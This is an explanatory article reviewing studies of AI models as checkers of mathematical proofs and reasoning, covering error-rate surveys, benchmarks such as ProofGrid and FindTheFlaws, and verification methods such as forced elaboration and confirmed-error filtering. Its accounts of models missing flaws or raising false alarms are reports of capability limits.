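In the older group, almost two thirds of the papers had a main theorem that was false as written. Most of these errors were harmless or easy to repair. In an "edge" finding, for example, a theorem about all whole numbers might fail for 0 when the author obviously meant positive numbers. About one paper in 17 had a major error.

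Every kind of finding became rarer after July. The fall in major errors is based on very few papers. Only two of the 137 papers from those months (1.5%) had one, and the true rate could be as high as 5%. The rise in papers without any counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much too large to be due to chance.

Gehrunger offers two explanations for the change. Authors may have started to run an AI check before posting and to fix what it finds, in which case the papers have improved. Many of his colleagues tell him they do this. Or more of the recent papers may be partly written by AI, and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-written argument. Over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI in this period. If this second explanation is right, the papers may be as bad as before, with the checker missing more of their errors.

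Even under the favourable explanation, the survey would exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a group of papers contains ten errors, and a model like GPT-6.1 Sol can find six of them. If the authors run such a model and fix all six, the next survey with a similar model will find no errors, although four remain. An independent check, such as human referees reviewing a sample of papers from both periods, would show how much the papers had changed.

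### Five flags, all of them right

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a smaller trial. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he checked each one himself and confirmed all five. Some of the flags were counterexamples to stated theorems.

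One of the five papers was his own, from 2023. He had long wondered about a subtle calculation in its last section. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes the kernels of certain maps, but that the theorem still seems to hold once this is corrected. His co-author had independently found the same mistake a few months earlier. The arXiv survey's search for counterexamples would have missed this error if the theorem is indeed true, because it tests only a theorem's statement, not its proof.

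Five correct flags out of five is encouraging but weak evidence, since a checker whose flags are right 60% of the time would produce such a run about one time in 13. Castillo-Ramirez's remark that a good flag takes little work to verify is more important. If a model claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm or dismiss the claim in minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. A vague complaint about an intricate lemma takes far longer to refute, because the reader has to check the lemma itself.

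Castillo-Ramirez's trial also found errors in far fewer papers than the survey did. In the survey, GPT-6.1 Sol found counterexamples in 36% of the older arXiv papers, even excluding the "edge" cases. Journals had accepted all of Castillo-Ramirez's papers, which may have removed some errors. The survey also used a different model, with instructions to look for counterexamples. An error rate measured this way depends on how the search is done as well as on the papers.

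### Estimating what a check missed

Castillo-Ramirez stresses that he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found none. The survey has the same limitation. GPT-6.1 Sol found a major error in 5.9% of the survey's papers, so the true share is at least that high if the counterexamples are correct. Nobody has measured what share of errors the model catches on this task, so it is unclear how much higher the true figure is.

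Catch rates from other tests give a wide range of estimates for the share of papers with a major error. If the model caught 71% of major errors, as GPT-5.5 did with Litvak's planted errors, about 8% of the papers would contain one. If it caught 26%, the looser figure from the withdrawn papers, the share would be about 23%. Neither rate really applies, because those tests used older models and other kinds of errors.

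Litvak considers a more careful version of this correction that treats each type of error separately. If reviewers catch only a tenth of one type, he suggests, one could assume that papers contain ten times as many as the reviewers report. But he doesn't think this would work yet, because if no system ever catches a type of error, zero reports are compatible with any number of them. In his own test, all the errors that no system caught were omissions, so a correction based on such tests would be least reliable for the flaws that are hardest to find.

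Withdrawn papers partly avoid this problem, because a person has already found the error. They are still a biased sample, because an author can withdraw a paper only for an error that somebody noticed, and unnoticed errors may well be harder for a model to find too.

### Unfamiliar mathematics in rigorous form

For some research-level proofs, experts have settled whether the argument works. Many of these proofs answer questions from First Proof, a set of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research and whose answers had never been made public. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) collected 21 AI-written answers to these questions, of which 11 are valid and ten are flawed. The valid ones may contain small omissions that are easy to fix.

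As a baseline, Sun gave GPT-5.4 each whole proof at very high reasoning effort and asked for a verdict. To get credit for rejecting a flawed proof, the model also had to identify a step that was wrong. It caught eight of the ten flawed proofs. Over three runs, its catch rate averaged 77% and its pass rate 76%.

Both flawed proofs that it accepted rely on false claims from areas of mathematics where the model's knowledge is limited, and present them as a rigorous argument. One is an answer to the seventh question by Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research. Two other checks that Sun built on the same model, both without special rules for outside theorems, also repeatedly accepted this answer. They tended to reject Aletheia's other answer to the seventh question, which experts consider valid.

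The model misses these errors because it lacks the knowledge to contradict a false claim that the proof states outright. It can judge only whether the claim looks like a theorem and whether the next step follows from it. With familiar mathematics, it could compare the claim with what it remembers. In silent repair, by contrast, the checker has the relevant knowledge and uses it to fill a gap in the proof. Sun's own method, which makes the checker support every outside result with a proof or a precise source, caught both flawed proofs.

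Another result complicates this explanation. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether a proof was correct, it judged all 21 proofs correctly, although it was very lenient in Kong and colleagues' test. The wording may have helped, as it did with Naik and colleagues' prompts. Sun suspects that the model had learned from public discussions of First Proof, in which case it may have recognised the right answers without checking the details. This is hard to rule out because the proofs and the experts' comments have been online for months.

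### False premises without a telltale phrase

In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) studied how false premises enter such proofs. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model from 2025, write eight proofs for three of the First Proof questions. All eight were wrong or incomplete, and each relied on at least one important claim it didn't justify.

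One question is whether a random field from quantum physics in three dimensions and a shifted copy of it have equivalent probability distributions. They don't, because some outcomes that are certain for one are impossible for the other. In one of its proofs, the model wrote that the field is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, and whether it holds is close to the question itself. The rest of the proof follows correctly from it, so the argument is valid from that point on but unsound. A checker that only tests whether each step follows from the last would approve it.

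Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried to catch these premises with a simple tool that searched for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument". A small model then judged whether each sentence made an important claim without support. All five of the tool's confirmed flags were right, but they covered only four of the eight proofs. The other four proofs contained none of the phrases. In one of them, the model that wrote the proof applied a real theorem to an integral with an extra factor that the theorem doesn't allow for. To catch that error, a checker has to compare the theorem's conditions with the integral in the proof.

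Checking references wouldn't have helped much either. An automatic search matched 16 of the proofs' 22 citations to real papers and was inconclusive for the other six, and the authors did not confirm that any source was invented. A reference check would also miss a false premise stated without a citation. The sample was eight proofs by one mid-sized model, so it can't show how common these problems are in the work of stronger systems. The authors who built the tool also decided what it should have found.

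They also describe an error that even a careful check of every step would miss. For a First Proof question about surfaces, a model correctly proved that it could smooth the surface near each corner, but it never showed that the separate smoothings fit together where they overlap. As in the missing-case proof, each part is correct and the flaw is in how the parts are combined. In a long paper, those parts may be many pages apart.

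### OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts

Even simple errors can reach the public. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

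According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper when it can't repair it. The report doesn't identify who or what found the sign error.

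OpenAI had warned readers that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes the company's note. A proof that passes Lean can't contain a slip of this sort.

The flaw in the slip proof is also a wrong sign, but in a long manuscript such an error is one line among hundreds or thousands. This case shows how far one local error can spread when papers build on each other. A checker that read only one of the two dependent manuscripts, and took the construction from the other work as given, could have followed every step without finding the mistake. The case shouldn't be counted as a failure by an AI checker, because it isn't clear what checks the three manuscripts went through before release.

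## Measuring how deep a check goes

Even when the result of a check is public, the verdict alone is little evidence of how deep the check went. A checker that rejects every argument containing a long formula will do better than chance if the flawed arguments in the test happen to contain long formulas more often, but it will fail on arguments where they don't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that research on overseeing AI systems has focused mostly on whether a judge reaches the right verdict, and far less on whether the judge found the real problem. They argue that without knowing what the judge objected to, we can't be as confident that a method will keep working on other material.

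A hypothetical example shows how much a single score can leave out. A checker reads 100 flawed arguments and a closely matched valid version of each. It flags 80 of the flawed arguments, locates the error in 60, and gives the right reason in 45. It also flags 25 of the valid versions.

| Score | Calculation | Invented checker | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (80 + 75) / 2 | 77.5% | 50% |
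| Pairs judged rightly, if errors are independent | 0.80 × 0.75 | 60% | 25% |
| Flawed arguments correctly explained | 45 / 100 | 45% | close to 0% |

The balanced accuracy of 77.5% includes all 80 correct rejections, even though 35 of them came without the right reason. By the definition used here, only 45 of the checks on flawed arguments were deep.

The pair score counts a pair only if the checker flags the flawed version and passes the twin. It also does not take the checker's reasons into account. The 60% figure assumes that mistakes on the two versions are independent. This is often false, because a checker that objects to something both versions share, such as unusual notation, will flag both. If all 25 flagged twins belong to pairs whose flawed version was also flagged, the checker judged only 55 pairs correctly.

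### Asking for the place, the reason or a counterexample

A test reveals more about how deep a check goes if it requires the checker to explain its verdict. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, do this with ProofGrid, a set of tests in which a program grades both the verdict and the explanation. In one test, each proof transforms a formula by replacing parts of it according to listed equations. For example, if equation E1 is f(x) = g(x, b), then the step from h(f(a), c) to h(g(a, b), c) is correct. To explain it, a model has to give the replaced part f(a), its exact position in the formula, the equation E1 and the result g(a, b). A step with a planted error might give g(a, d) as the result or cite the wrong equation.

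The test has 200 proofs, 103 sound and 97 flawed. The table first shows the percentage of proofs on which a model gave the right verdict. In the second percentage, a sound proof counts only if the model also explained every step. In the third, that requirement still applies, and a flawed proof counts only if the model also diagnosed the error.

| Model | Right verdict | + sound proofs explained | + errors diagnosed |
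|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 93 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 82 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 74 | 71 |
| o4-mini | 69 | 62 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | 51 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 32 | 4 |

Claude Opus 4.5's fall from 99% to 71% may not reflect much shallow checking, because nearly all of it comes from the sound proofs. Having to diagnose errors lowered its score by only three points, or about six of the 97 flawed proofs, so it almost always identified the error. But it made mistakes in explaining about 50 of the 103 sound proofs. Across the models, the most common mistake in these explanations was the position. Models often named the right part, equation and result but gave a slightly wrong position. A model that does this has arguably checked the step. GPT-4o is a much clearer case of shallow checking, since it gave the right verdict and the wrong diagnosis for more than half of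 the flawed proofs.

A model can have a small gap between verdicts and explanations and still check poorly. In a harder test, Arkoudas and Batzoglou used 50 proofs in a simple logical language, each between 720 and 987 lines long, and planted one error in each of nine. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 69%, and on 65% when it also had to identify the error. The gap is only four points, but accepting all 50 proofs would have given the right verdict on 82%.

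Written reasons can also show that a model had no basis for its verdict. GPT-4.1 rejected one sound proof, but when asked to describe the error, it went through several steps, found each one correct and concluded that the proof was correct. DeepSeek-V3's descriptions averaged 424 characters when it wrongly rejected a proof and 281 when it correctly described an error, so a long objection is some evidence of a false alarm. For proofs in prose, the checking prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* requires the model to quote the phrase or equation where each problem occurs, so a reader can at least confirm that the passage exists.

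A counterexample is an explanation that a program can verify without knowing where the argument's flaw is. For a formal argument, the counterexample is a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, one flawed argument says that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. A world with two people refutes it if both live at the Vatican, only one is a pope, and "John Paul II" is the name of the other.

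Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, had ten models build countermodels for 300 invalid arguments. In a separate test, the models had to pick which of six candidate conclusions followed from given premises. GPT-4o picked correctly 86.3% of the time but built a correct countermodel only 10.0% of the time. On the same two tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.2% and 13.3%, and the reasoning model o3 scored 98.8% and 98.7%.

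The low countermodel scores suggest that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash don't decide what follows by searching for a world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The scores don't prove that the verdicts are shallow, because the two tests differ in other ways. The countermodel problems are written in logical symbols, while the others are written in sentences. A person can also often see that an inference is bad without being able to write out a complete countermodel. About 27% of the failed countermodels were incomplete or malformed. Training a small Llama model on 100,000 countermodel problems raised its countermodel score from 0% to 23% but didn't make it better at picking conclusions.

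### Comparing the reason with an expert's

No program can decide whether a checker's explanation of a flaw in a prose argument is right. An expert has to write down what is wrong with the argument, and someone has to compare the checker's explanation with the expert's note. FindTheFlaws provides such notes for five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the artificial language Lojban.

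The programming dataset also shows that a bad argument can accompany a correct verdict. GPT-4 wrote an argument for the correct verdict on each of 648 attempted solutions to programming problems, and two programmers examined each argument. They found problems in 323 of them, almost half. However, GPT-4 hadn't reached all of the verdicts itself. Recchia and colleagues had chosen faulty programs whose bugs GPT-4 had missed, so they had to tell it that there was a bug and ask it to explain. About half of the arguments therefore justify a verdict that GPT-4 was given, and problems may be less common in its arguments for correct verdicts it reached itself.

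The experts' notes are an imperfect standard because the experts sometimes disagree. In the arguments about surgery, at least one of two medical reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but the other reviewer saw no problem with 479 of those. The dataset labels such sentences ambiguous. If a checker objects to one, there is no agreed answer to compare its objection with.

Comparing objections with notes is slow, so researchers usually leave it to a language model. This can bias the score in either direction, because the matching model may accept a vague complaint that mentions the right paragraph or reject a correct explanation in unfamiliar words. In the test on withdrawn papers, a looser matching rule raised the best system's score by more than half. If the checker is based on the same model, the matching model may also make the same mistakes, and so mark the checker's errors as correct.

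Models also differ in what they count as a flaw. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had three models list the flaws in the same 3,000 records of reasoning about software security. One model reported about 21,000 flaws, and the other two reported about 10,000 each. Having people mark a random sample of proposed matches would show how far a matching model departs from human judgment. The sample should include both matches the model accepted and matches it rejected.

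### Auditing the reasoning behind correct verdicts

Hu and colleagues studied arguments about whether a piece of code is vulnerable to attack. One common fault, called use-after-free, occurs when a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it as if it still held the old data. In their example, a function removes an entry from a cache. An early line only updates an index, but a misleading comment suggests that it deletes the entry, so a model reported that the next line uses deleted data. The real fault comes later, when the program deletes the entry and then reads its name to write a log message. The model correctly judged the code vulnerable, but a programmer who relied on its explanation would fix the wrong line.

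To find such cases automatically, Hu and colleagues had models fill in a structured record instead of writing free prose. The record lists the variables, each operation on them and how it changes the memory's state, and the verdict. Their auditing system, VERA, checks the record against the code and for internal consistency, mostly by fixed rules. The table shows the percentage of records with each type of flaw across six models combined.

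| Flaw in the record | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables or operations missing or invented | 51 | 48 |
| Steps refer to an undeclared path through the code | 23 | 22 |
| Steps missing from the trace | 31 | 31 |
| Wrong change of state | 39 | 39 |
| Verdict doesn't fit the rest of the record | 64 | 59 |

The reasoning behind correct verdicts was no better than the reasoning behind incorrect ones. This is strong evidence that a correct verdict on this task isn't a reliable sign of good reasoning, but much weaker evidence about checkers in general, because the models were bad at the task. In a smaller audit by two security experts, four models, including two from the main test, gave the correct verdict only 46% to 60% of the time. When verdicts are barely better than coin tosses, many of the correct ones are luck, so we would expect the reasoning behind correct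 and incorrect verdicts to be equally bad. The comparison would be more informative for a checker that is right 95% of the time.

Some of the flaws may also be poor record-keeping. The audit counts a flaw when a model leaves a variable off the list, even if the variable doesn't affect its argument. A model can also reach its verdict in some other way and then fill in the record badly. The audit measures whether the stated argument is sound, which matters to the programmer who has to act on it, but not whether that argument produced the verdict.

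### Comparing a flawed argument with its twin

In the experts' audit, the models judged 64 pairs of functions. Each pair consists of a function with a use-after-free fault and its valid twin, the same function after a repair. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome. Hu and colleagues published the accuracy, the false alarm rate and the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions. The other figures are approximate because they are calculated from these.

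| Model | Faulty version flagged | Repaired version flagged | Both flagged | Only faulty flagged | Only repaired flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 49 | 44 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 | 38 | 33 | 23 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | 46 | 42 | 22 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66 | 74 | 58 | 8 | 16 |

GPT-5.5 judged 25% of the pairs correctly, the same as tossing a coin for each version. If its errors on the two versions had been independent, it would have scored about 35%. It usually gave both versions the same verdict, which suggests that it was responding to code they shared. VERA found the same tendency in the larger test, where the records for both versions contained identical errors in 32% of 777 pairs.

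GPT-5.5 still did better than chance. When it flagged only one version of a pair, it flagged the faulty one about five times as often as the repaired one, whereas random guessing would flag each equally often. The pair score alone doesn't show this, so it's worth reporting how often each outcome occurred.

Even a perfect pair score doesn't prove that the checks were deep. The small models that judged the sums about Jane's apples could get some pairs right by detecting that two numbers differed. A good pair therefore has to remove surface clues as well as keep the wording close. The twin also has to be sound, which is hard to guarantee for real code because fixing one fault can leave another. Where no minimal edit exists, researchers can write twins that match less closely, as with the sound arguments that use a fallacy's scheme.

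### Planting defects that a program can find

Some defects in everyday arguments are structural, and a simple program can find them exactly. An argument graph links statements to the conclusions they support or attack. If A supports B, B supports C, and C supports A, the graph contains a circle, which is the structure of circular reasoning.

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) took 112 short texts with human-annotated graphs and made 404 altered graphs, each with one planted defect. The defects were circles, missing fields, duplicate labels, and links to statements that don't exist. Gemini 3.7 Flash and a program that applies fixed rules each checked every graph three times.

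Gemini flagged between 96% and 100% of each type of defect in at least one of the three runs. It caught 97% of the circles in every run, although finding a circle requires following several links, whereas a missing field is visible in one place. So the model could detect more than local defects, at least in these graphs, which have only three to ten statements.

Gemini's weakness was that it objected to the structure of 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%). It made this mistake more often when a graph contained an exception (a statement that blocks an argument if true), because it sometimes treated the exception as support. The program made no mistakes and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for Gemini.

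The program's perfect score was guaranteed, because the researchers planted only defects it could detect and discarded one altered graph in which it found something else. The program also can't judge whether a statement is a good reason for the conclusion it supports, so a terrible argument can pass its check. Gemini did detect problems of meaning. It made 218 objections to argument scheme labels, which the researchers had assigned mechanically. Bąba and Chudziak consider most of these objections correct, and they left them out of the false alarm rate.

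### Whether the problem needs the depth claimed for it

A logic problem with a long proof may also have a shorter one, so long proofs can make a test look deeper than it is. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) measures how many steps a problem actually requires. It calls a step mandatory if it occurs in every possible proof. To test a step, a program forbids it and searches for another way to reach the conclusion.

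The popular datasets ProofWriter and FLD×2 both label some problems as five steps deep. The ProofWriter problems that were checked averaged 4.74 mandatory steps, so the label was nearly accurate. The FLD×2 problems averaged only 2.08 mandatory steps, and their shortest proofs averaged 3.08 steps.

The number of mandatory steps depends on which rules of inference are allowed. Suppose that a is true, and that a implies b, b implies c, c implies d, d implies e and e implies f. If the solver may only use a statement and an implication to derive the next statement, it must derive b, c, d, e and f in turn, so all five steps are mandatory. But if it may also join implications, it can skip b by combining "a implies b" with "b implies c" to get "a implies c". There are then 42 proofs without superfluous steps, and no step occurs in all of them. Each of these proofs still has five steps and uses every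 premise, so the problem hasn't become trivial. A low count of mandatory steps can therefore mean either that a problem is easy or that it has many equally long solutions.

Other measurements don't depend on the rules. In ProverQA, another logic dataset, 54% of the problems labelled hard can be solved with fewer premises than the official solution uses, compared with 8% of those labelled easy. A dataset about objects moving between boxes has an even simpler shortcut. In its basic version, the last sentence that names an object always reveals where the object is, so a model never has to follow the moves.

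Juran and colleagues studied solving rather than checking, but a checker that solves the problem itself and compares conclusions can use the same shortcuts and may never examine the steps it skipped. To test depth, researchers should plant the error in a step the conclusion depends on, or the grader should require the checker to say where the error is.

When Juran and colleagues built problems in which every planned step was mandatory, some models did much worse as the number of steps grew. At a low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b solved 89% of the problems with one to three mandatory steps, 40% of those with four to seven and 10% of those with 13 or more. It usually erred by answering that nothing followed because a premise was missing. In every such error that the researchers traced, the premise was in the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all of these problems, so they were solvable as written.

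Difficulty depends on more than the number of mandatory steps. Two sets of planning problems, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, differ only in the names of things. Models released before OpenAI's o1 solved up to 62.6% of the first set but under 5% of the second.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of these tests rely on planted errors, because the tester then knows where the flaw is and can compare the flawed version with the sound original. PRMBench, a large 2025 benchmark for process reward models, uses this method. A language model rewrote correct math solutions to introduce particular kinds of error, such as circular steps, contradictions and missing conditions, so researchers can score each kind separately.

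Planting errors takes care. For the mathematics and science part of FindTheFlaws, GPT-4 corrupted expert solutions to 187 questions, and Recchia and colleagues reviewed the results by hand. They kept only 95, partly because some of the errors weren't reasonable and partly because some original solutions were wrong or too brief to verify. In four of those 95, the corrupted solution still reached the right answer. For another dataset, of graduate-level science questions, experts revised most of GPT-4's flawed drafts to make the errors subtle enough to mislead people outside the field.

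Choosing which errors to keep can also favour some models over others. The programming dataset contains only bugs that GPT-4 had failed to find, which makes it especially hard for GPT-4. Another model may score higher because it misses different bugs, even if it is no better overall.

Natural errors avoid these problems, but they are slow to label and the labels are less certain. The medical dataset consists of GPT-4's answers to exam questions, and clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer, so Recchia and colleagues left those out of their evaluation. The reasoning may well be hardest to judge on the omitted questions.

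Hu and colleagues tried to show that their planted errors resemble natural ones. They sorted the roughly 41,000 flaws that the three models had reported in unaltered records, and all but 21 fitted the categories used for planting. If the models' reports are right, the planted types occur naturally, but a planted error can be easier to notice than a natural error of the same type. ProofGrid's main test of logical proofs contains both planted errors and errors that models made, and reporting results for each separately would help measure this difference.

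### Repeating the check

A checker that gives different verdicts on the same argument can't have a firm understanding of its flaw. Bąba and Chudziak found that Gemini 3.7 Flash changed its verdict across three identical calls on 6.2% of the correct graphs, even though they had set the model to vary its output very little. It was steadier on the planted defects, and the three runs always agreed on duplicate labels, false links and circles.

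Running the same prompt again doesn't reveal every kind of inconsistency, however. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models sometimes rejected a step in one proof and accepted the same kind of step in another. In ordinary logic, "it is not the case that both not-B and A" implies "B or not-A". In ProofGrid's language, this takes two steps. One rule gives "not-not-B or not-A", and a second removes the double negation. GPT-5 objected in three proofs to a shortcut that combined the two steps, but accepted the same shortcut in a fourth.

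To detect whether a model judges the same step inconsistently, a tester has to put that step into several arguments. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also took steps out of their context. They report that models often make logical errors when writing proofs but recognise and reject the same inferences when shown them on their own.

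## Methods for deeper checking and their costs

If models recognise a bad inference more easily on its own, deeper checks may depend more on a procedure that presents each inference to the model than on a better model. Varied prompts and longer thinking both help, while majority votes add little. Several newer methods go further and specify what a checker must write down before accepting or rejecting an argument.

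### Expanding every step

In June 2026 Sun replaced the search for errors with a writing task. The checker has to expand each step of a proof in full, and a step that resists expansion becomes a suspect. We can call this forced elaboration. It works like this:

1. The checker splits the proof into single deductions and marks each one "open".
2. For an open step, it writes a longer derivation of the same conclusion and lists everything the derivation uses: statements from the proof itself, outside results, and routine algebra or logic. Each outside result needs an exact statement and either a proof or a precise source.
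3. If everything on the list has support, the step becomes "verified". It becomes "flawed" only if the checker can show a concrete fault, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions fail. If the checker merely can't finish the derivation, the step stays open.
4. Before rejecting the proof, the checker looks at the fault again and reopens the step if the fault is only a quibble.
5. The checker accepts the proof when every step is verified. It rejects the proof after a confirmed fault, or after five rounds in a row without progress.

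The instructions also forbid silent repair, where the checker replaces the author's inference with a different argument. In the missing-case proof, the final "hence" requires the statement that every real number is at least 1 or at most 0. The proof doesn't contain that statement, no source supports it, and 1/2 refutes it.

On 21 answers to First Proof questions, this checker rejected all ten flawed proofs, each at a step that was actually wrong, and accepted eight of the 11 valid ones. It gave the same verdicts in three separate runs. Sun also had the same model read each proof sentence by sentence without the rules about sources. This simpler check caught nine flawed proofs and accepted nine valid ones, so both methods judged 18 of the 21 correctly. The flawed proof it missed was Aletheia's answer to the seventh question, which made a false claim about unfamiliar mathematics. The rules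 about sources should expose that kind of error, but this is only one proof. With a sample this small, catching ten out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate of about 70%. The study also has a single author, and nobody else has repeated it.

The checker's three false alarms came from its strictness. Two were on valid answers to the tenth question, which divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem's definition allows those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive in this setting. The third was on an answer to the seventh question, which relies on a property that specialists assume for the groups involved. The checker accepted that answer once Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's conditions.

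A checker that isn't allowed to fill gaps will also reject arguments whose gaps are harmless. We can call these pedantic rejections, the opposite of silent repair. They do less damage if the checker gives its reason, because a specialist who reads "this needs the diagonal entries to be positive" can settle the matter in a minute.

### Checking a proof in blocks

In Pseudo-Formalization, a method from Barkallah and colleagues, a model first rewrites the whole proof as blocks in ordinary language. Each block has its own premises, conclusion and short proof, and the model records which other blocks it relies on. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct. A further model call collects the objections and drops those that are too minor for the chosen level of strictness.

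One Olympiad solution shows why this can help. It proved that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, and later treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. Someone reading the full solution can easily misremember the earlier result as stronger than it was. The rewritten version includes the exact result as a premise of the block that misuses it, and the checker caught the error.

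On Hard2Verify, eight runs of the block method caught about as many wrong steps as eight runs of an ordinary prompt, with 28% fewer false alarms per solution. Barkallah and colleagues also tested 16 proofs from First Proof's second round of questions, in which referees had identified 24 errors. An error counted as caught only if the checker gave both the right place and the right reason. With GPT-5.5, one run of the block method caught 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for one run of an ordinary prompt, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of each method's objections matched a referee's.

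Long papers remain hard to check. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The block method did better than the ordinary prompt, but even after eight runs both missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

The method is weakest at the rewriting step, because the model may improve the argument as it rewrites it and then check a proof that differs from the original. To prevent this, the model also compares the two versions and corrects discrepancies, and results were worse without this step. Judging the rewritten proof in a single call instead of block by block still beat the ordinary prompt, so part of the benefit comes from writing the premises out.

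### Accounting for every change

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, apply a stricter rule about premises. Their system turns an answer into a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem. A model then checks whether the justification covers the entire change. If a step depends on an unstated premise, that premise has to appear as a new line, where the model can detect that nothing supports it.

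To test this, the researchers had a model write 95 arguments, each with one planted error, in 15 subjects from algebra to economics. GPT-5.5 judged the arguments both in this format and as ordinary text.

| Planted error | Caught with justified changes | Caught in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
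| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The format made a difference almost only for hidden premises, as Saldivar and Slivinski's analysis predicts. Unlike an unstated premise, a wrong sum is visible in any format. This result is some of the best evidence that a procedure can help with omissions in particular.

The same analysis identifies errors that the format can't expose. If the first state misreads "at most" in the problem as "at least", every later change can still be justified. A word can also shift its meaning gradually over several steps without any one step looking wrong, which is how some equivocations work. The method also depends on the model listing every change accurately, and no program enforces this.

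To limit pedantic rejections, another model reviews each rejection and can overrule it only if every objection is trivial. The system can also add a standard convention of the field as an explicit premise if a published source supports it. A checker with this rule could accept the proofs about the matrix and state what it assumed.

On real answers the advantage mostly disappears. The researchers ran the system on 185 expert-level questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. When two other models simply rated their confidence in each answer, 97 of one model's 105 highest-rated answers were correct, as were 98 of the other's. The format also led the system to decline 58 of the 155 answers that the solving model had got right. The test scored only final answers, so it can't show whether the accepted arguments were any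 sounder.

### Confirming an error before rejecting

Finding an error requires searching a whole proof, but confirming a suspected error requires examining only one claim. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. One model call searches the whole proof for possible errors, and further calls search its halves and quarters, always with the full proof available. A validator then classifies each suspected error 16 times as not real, minor or substantial. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes for any one suspected error, and the system rejects the proof if the score passes a threshold.

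To limit false alarms, the researchers raise the threshold until the system rejects no more than, say, 5% of the sound proofs, then measure how many flawed ones it still catches. They deliberately use weak models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve. The table gives catch rates for gpt-oss-120b with false alarms capped at 5%. FirstProof-Eval consists of answers to First Proof questions. The voting method rejects a proof when enough of 16 ordinary verdicts are negative.

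| Test | Voting | Confirmed errors | Confirmed errors, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Suppose an expert has 1,000 candidate proofs, of which ten are sound. At the FirstProof-Eval rates, filtering by voting would leave about 635 flawed proofs to read, and filtering by confirmed errors would leave about 416. This would reduce the reading, but the expert would still have to read hundreds of flawed proofs for ten sound ones.

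The researchers chose these thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test, which makes every method in the table look better than it should. In a fairer test with gpt-oss-120b, they chose the threshold on 100 other sound Putnam solutions. The system then rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and two of 50 sound ones, while voting with its own threshold rejected no solutions of either kind. So the method seems to work on new proofs, at least when they resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

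While preparing Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues found that five of the 42 solutions labelled entirely sound were flawed, and a human expert confirmed this. Four contain a false step, and the fifth leaves out half of the proof. Earlier tests on this benchmark therefore counted some correct rejections as false alarms.

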